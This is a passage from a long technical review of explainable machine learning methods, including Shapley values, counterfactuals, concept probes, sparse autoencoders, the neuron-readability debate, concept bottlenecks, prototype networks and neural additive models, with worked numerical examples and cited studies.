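| Marginal: values from other cases in the data, whatever the known features are | Which inputs does the model use? | The model has to score unrealistic cases |
| Conditional: values that are likely given the known features | How much does knowing this feature change the expected prediction? | Features that the model ignores can get credit |

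Lundberg and Lee's argument applies to each option separately. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that the options give very different results and concluded that this makes the claim of a unique solution meaningless.

A fixed baseline needs only one prediction per combination, but an arbitrary choice in how the data are coded can change the result. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model in which one input is a person's sex and the baseline is zero. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, even though the man is the same and the models are equivalent. Using the average as the baseline avoids this problem, but for a yes-or-no feature the average is a value no real person has. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point.

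Marginal and conditional removal agree when features are independent, but when features are correlated, marginal removal can create unrealistic cases. For example, it can pair one patient's body mass index of 19 with another patient's weight of 120 kg, which would require a height of about 2.5 metres. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the cases that marginal removal creates for two correlated features, and some lie far outside the training data. The model's predictions for such cases are extrapolations, but they are still used to compute the explanation.

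Conditional removal avoids impossible patients, but it can credit inputs that the model ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a model whose output is x₁ and that ignores a second input, x₂. Suppose each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, they agree 90% of the time, and both are 1 in the case to explain. The output is 1, compared with an average of 0.5. Marginal removal credits x₁ with the whole difference of 0.5. Conditional removal gives 0.3 to x₁ and 0.2 to x₂, because knowing only that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9.

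*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in health data on 25,535 people. Its linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Conditional removal gave credit to body mass index, even though the model did not use it as an input.

They argue that the right choice depends on the user's purpose, and they tested this on two tasks. In the first, loan applicants could set their highest-ranked features to the average. Rankings from marginal removal lowered the predicted risk of default much more than rankings from conditional removal. This result was nearly guaranteed, since in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value equals the change from setting it to its average. The second task is more informative for biologists. Using real gene activity from leukaemia patients, they simulated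 a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional removal spread the credit back over the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for an experiment, but not to an engineer debugging the model.

Conditional removal is also harder to do. Very few people in a dataset have a height of exactly 5.879 feet, so the program usually has to learn the likely values with another model, whose accuracy is difficult to check. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional removal, but Kernel SHAP uses marginal removal by default. Biologists who keep the default settings therefore learn which genes the model uses, which may be only some of the genes that carry the information.

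### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation leaves out the division of credit and gives a changed input, close to the original, for which the model would predict something else. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) finds one by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the prediction for the new input x′ is from the desired prediction y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the original input x. The program starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, and raises λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. The search is most efficient when gradients are available, although the explanation shows only an input and a prediction.

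The distance d divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adds up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features. The wetter concrete mix from the earlier example scored −1. To reach a score of 0, an engineer could add 0.2 of cement or remove 0.25 of water. If both ingredients vary equally in the data, adding cement is the closer counterfactual. If water typically varies twice as much as cement, removing water is closer. The model is the same in both cases, so the advice depends on the choice of scaling, which the engineer may never see.

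Starting the search from several random points can give several counterfactuals, which is useful because a single one might involve only things the person can't change. If a counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the decision depended on race. If it doesn't, race may still have mattered, because each counterfactual shows only some of what the decision depends on. Counterfactuals also describe the model's behavior, not the effects of real interventions. Entering a lower blood pressure might change a patient's predicted outcome, but that doesn't mean treating the patient's blood pressure would change the actual outcome.

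### Realistic images and the generator's own habits

For images, the closest counterfactual is usually useless to a person, because tiny changes to many pixels can reverse a prediction without visibly altering the image. Researchers who study attacks on classifiers call such changes adversarial perturbations.

Most counterfactual methods for images use a generative model, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. The usual kinds are generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a network that separates real images from generated ones, and diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes a diffusion method that passes the classifier's gradients through the process of adding and removing noise, to avoid adversarial changes. In its examples, the prediction changes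 from "blond" to "not blond" when the method darkens the hair or adds a beard. A beard has no bearing on hair colour, so the second change suggests that the classifier relies on a shortcut. Other researchers have used generated X-rays to expose shortcuts, and a user study has compared counterfactuals with LIME.

A generator can also make changes that the classifier does not use. Suppose a classifier recognises pneumonia by a hazy patch in the lung, while the generator has learned that patients with pneumonia often have breathing tubes. The generated "pneumonia" image may contain both haze and a tube. Only the haze changed the prediction, but a radiologist who compares the image with the original could reasonably conclude that the classifier relies on tubes. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) objects that such methods explain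 one black box with another. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also discusses counterfactuals that do not match the classifier's own logic.

Kelly and colleagues produce counterfactuals without a generator. For a brain scan that the classifier labels as healthy, their program finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as a tumour. An earlier search over combinations of regions has already found a minimal set of pixels in that second scan that is enough for the tumour label. The program shifts a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the label changes. If the label stays the same, it tries a larger rectangle. In tests on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, the counterfactuals stayed closer to the originals than those from generative methods. The altered patch may look nothing like a real tumour, but Kelly and colleagues consider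 this acceptable because an auditor wants to know what the classifier will label as a tumour, even if it looks implausible to a doctor.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets stricter conditions for a faithful counterfactual. The image should be realistic, images very close to it should also get the new label, and the change should go straight across the classifier's decision boundary. Nobody can check these conditions directly for real images, so the paper tests whether the counterfactual also changes a retrained model's prediction. If it does, it is less likely to depend on a quirk of one network's weights. This test would not catch the breathing tube, though, because the haze beside it could change both models' predictions. Erasing the tube and running the original classifier again would catch it.

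### Masks on molecules and other graphs

Many models in chemistry are graph neural networks. They treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and repeatedly update the numbers that describe each atom using those of its neighbours. Deleting an atom to test its effect on the prediction can break a ring and leave a fragment that makes no chemical sense. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* (Mahindran, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to perturbing molecules and uses gradient methods instead.

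GNNExplainer learns a mask, which gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 instead of removing it outright. The mask preserves the original prediction while giving as few edges as possible a high weight. GNNExplainer learns it by gradient descent, so it needs more access to the model than occlusion does. The bonds it highlights may be scattered over the molecule. SubgraphX, a related method, searches for connected pieces, but it can split a nitro group, which chemists treat as a unit, into separate nitrogen and oxygen atoms.

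Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*, mask only pieces that chemists recognise. Their method, substructure mask explanation (SME), cuts a molecule into functional groups, into ring systems and side chains, or at bonds that a chemist could plausibly form in a synthesis. It then masks a piece and measures the change in the prediction. In one molecule that can damage DNA, SME found both known toxic parts, a nitro group and a system of fused rings. GNNExplainer marked isolated bonds, and SubgraphX marked a single ring. This comparison mainly shows that SME's explanation is more plausible to a chemist. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that chemically sensible pieces can hide a senseless pattern the network has learned from its data.

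Wu and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly. They replaced a methyl group in one molecule with other functional groups and compared the model's new solubility predictions with the average attributions of those groups. The rank correlation was 0.88, so the attributions were a good guide to how this model would respond to a substitution.

Like occlusion, SME works poorly when features can substitute for each other. In another molecule, which had three toxic groups, masking the amino group changed the toxicity score by only 0.003 because the other two were enough to keep the prediction near 1. In two further molecules, SME attributed almost none of the prediction to the toxic groups and a large share to a benzene ring, because masking the ring left no toxic group intact. By masking combinations of pieces, the researchers found all the toxic groups in the molecules they tested.

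SME scored the isocyanate group as making molecules safer, although chemists know it is toxic. The training data contained only nine molecules with this group, and seven of them were non-toxic. The model also misclassified the one such molecule in the test set, which was toxic. A reader would need to know some chemistry to notice that the score had the wrong sign and ask for more examples.

Explanations of this kind have also helped in the search for antibiotic substructures (Guzzi, Defilippo and colleagues, 2026, *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*). In that study's antibacterial models, the 20 most important features had an average overlap of 0.54 between independently trained versions, or about 14 shared features out of 20. A chemist who explains only one trained model can't tell which of its 20 features would survive retraining. Allemailem, Almatroudi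 and Alnajim (2026), in *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, warn of a further bias in graphs that link drugs, proteins and diseases. Even a faithful explanation may highlight a protein because it has many connections or because researchers have studied it heavily, rather than because it plays a part in the disease.

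## Finding concepts inside a trained network

In the earlier example of diabetic eye disease, a heatmap could not show the eye specialist which property of a lesion's edges the network used. Concept methods try to identify such properties from the network's internal activity. For each image, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. If photographs of lesions with sharp edges lie further along some direction in this space than photographs of lesions with blurred edges, that direction may represent "sharp edge". An expert can supply examples of a concept and have a program find the direction, or a program can search for directions on its own and people can try to name them afterwards.

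### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small model that predicts a concept from the activations of one layer. Researchers fit only the probe and leave the network as it is. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess ideas in a program that had learned the game by playing against itself. If z is the list of activations and c is the true value of a concept, such as the difference in the number of pawns, the probe's weights w and constant b minimise

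average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ × Σ|wᵢ|

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player still has both bishops, the probe converts w · z + b into a probability. The probe is scored on positions that were not used to fit it.

A probe may score highly only because the concept is easy to work out from the raw board. For comparison, McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the board itself, to the same network before training, when its weights were random, and to random labels. Many studies could use an untrained network as a comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists reports of probes, attribution methods and sparse autoencoders that gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a dead salmon in a brain scanner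 was shown photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of tests.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. In the small concrete network from earlier, suppose the price of a mix is 5 × cement − 2 × water. Whenever both units are active, 3A + B equals this price, so a probe would read it without error. But the network's output is A − 3B. Raising A by 3 and B by 1 raises the probe's estimate of the price by 10 and leaves the predicted strength unchanged.

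A poor score is also ambiguous, because the activations may lack the concept or encode it in a way the probe can't detect. For example, no linear probe can reliably detect a concept that holds when exactly one of two units is active, even though the two activations determine it completely.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed for 116 concepts of their own, along with the components that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, adds up to evaluate a position. They took the positions from 100,000 human games. For many concepts, the probes were inaccurate until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth of the network's 20 blocks. In 2022 this was striking evidence that a network could learn human concepts without any human data.

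The mismatches are at least as interesting to a chess player. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier and then harder to read from AlphaZero's activity as the network grew stronger. The researchers also examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula apparently still counted the queen, while AlphaZero's activity already reflected its likely loss.

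These findings do not establish that AlphaZero chooses moves by considering threats or king safety, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows correlation, not causation. Later researchers instead extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

### Concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks whether the output responds to a concept's direction. For the eye specialist it would work like this:

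1. Gather photographs of sharp-edged lesions and a second set of randomly chosen retinal photographs.
2. Record one layer's activations for all of them and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the sharp-edged examples, is the concept activation vector v.
3. Take a new image from the class of interest, such as "severe disease", and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. Its product with v is the directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the activity moves towards the concept.
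4. Repeat this for many images of the class and count how often the derivative is positive.
5. Do the same with directions fitted to random sets of photographs, and compare.

In a layer with two units, v might be (0.6, 0.8). For an image with a gradient of (2, −1), the directional derivative is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so a move towards "sharp edge" raises the score for severe disease. For another image, with a gradient of (0.5, −1), the derivative is −0.5. If 80 of 100 images give a positive derivative, the TCAV score is 0.8.

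Images of the same class often have similar gradients, so even a meaningless direction can score far from 0.5. A score of 0.8 can therefore be much weaker evidence than 80 heads in 100 tosses of a coin, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries. The concrete network is an extreme case. Its output is A − 3B, so the gradient with respect to the two units is (1, −3) for every mix, and almost any direction scores exactly 0 or 1. Researchers therefore compare the concept's score with those of random directions. A score of 0.8 stands out if 50 random directions score between 0.4 and 0.6, but not if they range from 0.1 to 0.9. Researchers also refit the concept's own direction against different random photographs to see whether its score is stable.

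The score counts how many derivatives are positive but ignores their size. Eighty derivatives of +0.01 and twenty of −0.5 also give a score of 0.8, although the average derivative is about −0.09. The choice of examples can also mislead. If all the sharp-edged photographs came from one clinic's camera, v may represent the camera rather than the sharp edges. Someone who knows the clinics is more likely to notice this than a programmer.

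A derivative also describes only a very small step. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to the model's activity at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated one. A direction therefore need not keep one meaning at every strength, though Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show how often ordinary concept directions behave this way.

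TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has thought of and collected examples for. Networks that developers train from the start to predict through named concepts have the same limitation.

### Superposition

Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which makes it harder to find concepts that nobody has listed by examining neurons one at a time. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others.

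Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose a network instead represents three features with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer recovers each feature by multiplying the activity by that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. When only the first feature is present, the activity is (1, 0) and the products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. The same works for the other two features, so two neurons can represent three features without error if only one is present at a time. When the first two features occur together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each feature is recovered at half strength. This loss matters little if features rarely occur together, and spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions.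 But the first neuron takes part in representing all three features, so its activation alone has no single meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. Researchers train it on the activity x of one layer of the original network:

- Encoder: fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · x + cⱼ)
- Decoder: x̂ = b + Σ fⱼ × dⱼ
- Loss: |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ fⱼ

The encoder computes how strongly each feature j is active. The decoder rebuilds the layer's activity by multiplying each feature's direction dⱼ, which has length 1, by that strength and adding up the results. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity in the features.

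Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x from the first two, at strengths of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, at a strength of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes the learned strengths slightly too low. With λ = 0.1, for example, a strength of 4.95 gives a slightly lower total loss than the correct 5. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) uses the same form of encoder in transcoders, a variant trained to reproduce what a component of the network computes. For the parts that determine attention in GPT-2, a small language model, about 10 to 20 features were active for each token.

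The features come without names. A person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, proposes a label, and then checks on new inputs whether the label predicts when the feature is active. A label based only on the strongest examples can be too narrow or wrong. If the network was trained on specialized data, such as proteins or brain scans, choosing a good label takes someone who knows the field.

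A correct label doesn't show how the feature affects the output. Researchers can estimate that effect by multiplying the feature's strength by the directional derivative along dⱼ. With a gradient of (2, −1), the feature in the example contributes 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the score. This estimate is exact if the rest of the network is linear and approximate otherwise, so researchers also subtract 5 × (0.6, 0.8) from the original activity, run the remaining layers and check whether the score falls by about 2. Subtracting from the original activity, instead of replacing it with x̂, keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the test.

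Those errors can be large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers takes several autoencoders, which can make this worse. In reply, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed but noted that converting prediction errors into computing power is difficult, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful. A feature may well be informative even if its dictionary misses a lot, but errors this large rule out treating the dictionary as a full account of what the layer does.

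Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a dictionary of perfect features would leave misleading connections, because the features would have to interact through a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. Two features that never occur together can then appear strongly connected. The researchers had earlier found that many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens.

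### The case that neurons are already readable

Sparse autoencoders are worth these losses only if the original neurons are hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that they mostly aren't. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that helped establish superposition, and now thinks that paper's interpretation of its main evidence was wrong.

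The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the Chinese technology site Leiphone, in *推翻一切！* (2026), Cammarata's team found that it detects V shapes, including foxes' faces and jets of water, and that round shapes push its activation the other way. To test what happens when a network runs short of neurons, the team cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons stayed readable and became broader, rather than taking on jumbled sets of features as superposition predicts. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier curve detectors. Features from a sparse autoencoder responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

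The essay's main estimate for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. The share of neurons with a single function must therefore be lower than 90% unless the two poles usually do related things. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single job. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which someone who had not watched it develop might call unrelated.

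Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado differs more from random text than from a passage about Utah. The descriptions were also good enough for a harder task, writing text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges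 and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

### Replies to Cammarata

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, supports part of the argument. It looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. In the cases the study sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

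A network could contain superposition even if its neurons are readable. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons Cammarata studied. Linsefors argues that compression is more necessary in the residual stream and that using it everywhere would create too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons even if the connections between them remain tangled.

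The number of neurons is a separate difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the count rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, nobody could read that many labels to explain one token. The study also found that Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%, when the count includes an always-on expert that Goodfire had left untouched. It did not test whether neurons have a single job, so the 90% figure still needs an independent check.

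testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, such as nonsense, patterns that appear only in the prompt, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. Others doubt the wider conclusion. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood share of the best models' inner workings at less than 0.01%, and Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that it is not a full solution and that the role of combinations of neurons remains open.

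Someone who wants to detect a known concept may not need to settle the dispute. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labelled examples and tested them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A radiologist with a few hundred labelled scans is therefore probably better off starting with a probe. Searching neurons or autoencoder features makes more sense when nobody knows in advance which concept matters, as in a recent study of a model that detects Alzheimer's disease.

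## Networks designed to be readable

A probe can find a concept only if the network has learned it in a form the probe can read. A developer who knows beforehand which concepts matter can instead build them into the network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) compared the two approaches on knee X-rays. Probes that read ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, from an ordinary network had an average error of 0.68, against 0.53 for a network trained to predict those concepts directly.

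Networks designed to be readable limit what the model can compute so that people can follow part of the computation. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then uses them to predict the output. A prototype network bases its prediction on comparisons between the input and stored images. A neural additive model learns one curve per input feature and adds the curves' values.

### Concept bottleneck models

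A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first predicts a fixed list of concepts from the input, and the second computes the answer from those predictions and nothing else. Suppose the second part of a model that grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3 is

grade = 0.1 + 0.5 × joint space narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

For one X-ray, the first part predicts a value of 2 for each concept, so the grade is 1.9. A radiologist who notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can change the spur's value to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.1. With an ordinary network, the radiologist could only accept or reject the 1.9.

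Every training image needs a label for each concept as well as for the answer. Koh and colleagues used 10 concepts for the knees and 112, such as wing colour, for photographs of 200 bird species. Developers can train the two parts separately, or train the first and then fit the second to its predictions. They can also train both together by minimising

Σ [L(f(g(x)), y) + λ × Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)]

Here g predicts the concepts c from the input x, f computes the answer y, and each L measures an error. The number λ sets the weight of errors in the concepts.

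On test X-rays, replacing two predicted concepts with their true values cut the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset's own labels, so the result shows the benefit of accurate corrections, not how well a practising doctor would make them. When λ was very small, however, the values in the concept layer no longer matched their names well, and inserting the true values made the grades slightly worse. Linear formulas are the easiest to read, but corrections helped less when the second part was linear, as in the example above. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

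A bottleneck can also make a network rely less on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for the jointly trained bottleneck. Several species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training.

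### Concepts that leak

The value for bone spurs may carry other information, although a radiologist will assume that it is only about bone spurs. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this problem, known as concept leakage, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They built a bottleneck model to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images included no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The model should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

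The concept layer passes on probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the first part might give the 9 a 0.03 probability of being a 4 and the 0 a probability of 0.001. The second part can learn to use that difference. Mahinpei and colleagues found this leakage even though they had trained the first part before introducing the odd-or-even task, so leakage does not require joint training.

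Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the answer depended on three unrelated concepts, but the bottleneck had room for only two. A network that received the true values of those two reached an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, because its two values also carried information about the third concept. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a bottleneck's concepts mean what their names suggest. Correcting a leaky concept also erases the extra information it carried, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this can lower accuracy.

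*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses rounding every concept to yes or no, which removes the small differences between probabilities. This may not be enough, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about the data. Confining the second part to the bottleneck can also make its answers much less accurate when important concepts are missing, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

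### Prototype networks

Prototype networks need no concept labels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell.
2. For each stored prototype, the network finds the cell whose numbers are closest to the prototype's. It converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant.
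3. The network multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to a stored woodpecker head, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a stored wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.891 to the woodpecker score. A birdwatcher can look at each pair of patches and judge whether they match.

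Training minimises, on average over the images,

classification error + λ₁ × d²(own) − λ₂ × d²(other)

where d²(own) is the squared distance from the image's closest cell to a prototype of the correct class, and d²(other) is the same for prototypes of all other classes. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of its class, which gives people a real picture to look at. Finally, it adjusts the weights and pushes those between a prototype and other classes towards zero, so that the network rarely counts a bird as a woodpecker because it does not look like a sparrow.

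ProtoPNet requires only image class labels, although Chen and colleagues also used bounding boxes to crop the birds in their main experiments. The bird network has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in total.

The weakness of the design is that the network measures similarity between lists of internal numbers, while a person compares pictures. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) notes that noise and JPEG compression artefacts can corrupt the similarity scores. Even when two patches look alike, the display doesn't show whether the network matched their colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2020) offers a post-hoc method for explaining the prototypes, so a network that is supposed to explain itself still needs a separate explanation. Some clinicians who used Nicolson and colleagues' prototype network could not see the resemblances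 it reported.

Later versions change the shape of the prototypes or how the network weighs them. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) describes Gen-ProtoPNet, which allows larger rectangular patches; XProtoNet, whose patches vary in size and position; and NP-ProtoPNet, which deliberately uses evidence against a class. These changes make the networks more flexible, but they don't show a viewer what two patches have in common.

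### Neural additive models

For tables of measurements, a simpler restriction is possible. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give each input its own small network and add up the outputs:

prediction = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

For a yes-or-no outcome, another function converts the sum into a probability. Each small network receives only one number, so a graph can show its output for every possible value. Together, the graphs describe the model exactly.

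The networks train together on the outcomes, without concept labels. Training minimises the sum of the prediction error, λ₁ × (1/K) × Σ fₖ(xₖ)², and a penalty on large weights. The middle term keeps each contribution near zero unless the data support a larger one.

Agarwal and colleagues trained such a model to predict deaths in intensive care and went through its curves with doctors. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with AIDS. The doctors thought this was probably right, although it looked like a mistake, because AIDS is more treatable than most other reasons for admission. Another curve, for how well oxygen passes into the blood, dropped suddenly at 332. Most patients had no such measurement, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The drop accurately showed how the model made predictions, but it came from how the hospital kept its records. Doctors often skip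 a measurement when a patient seems healthy in that respect, so the model had learned to treat a missing value as a good sign.

This design leaves out interactions. In the earlier flu example, part of the score came from the combination of fever and cough. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the best-fitting sum of separate contributions gives 0 with neither symptom, 0.4 with fever alone, 0.3 with cough alone and 0.7 with both. The two scores for a single symptom are 0.1 too high, and the other two are 0.1 too low. A doctor who reads the curves would not learn that the symptoms matter most in combination. Developers can add terms for pairs of inputs, but each pair adds a graph that is harder to read than a curve.

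Other curves can also fit the data. Agarwal and colleagues trained a second version from units that can produce sudden jumps. It predicted deaths about as well as the version with ordinary units, but its curves were much more jagged. When inputs are correlated, credit can also shift from one curve to another without changing the model's predictions much. A biologist who finds an interesting bump in a curve should therefore check whether it reappears after retraining.

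### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's creators, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions should rely on readable models wherever possible. She objects that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, its user can't tell which cases fall in the other 10%. Even full agreement would not prove that the two use the same information. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. An explanation based on race could reproduce many of its predictions, although the model never uses race.

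Rudin's main practical example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Judges may not know that the score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so they can't adjust for it. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

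Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least as a general rule. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while readable results helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions much more. Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate, readable models. Many different models often fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and if this group, called a Rashomon set, is large, it probably includes a readable model. This is a reason to look for one but doesn't guarantee that it exists for a particular task.

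Rudin proposes two rules for black-box models. One would ban them from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The other, weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of readable methods on the same task.

### Replies about accuracy, labels and images

*Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off as still contentious. The designs in this section give mixed evidence:

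| Readable network | Task and measure | Readable | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
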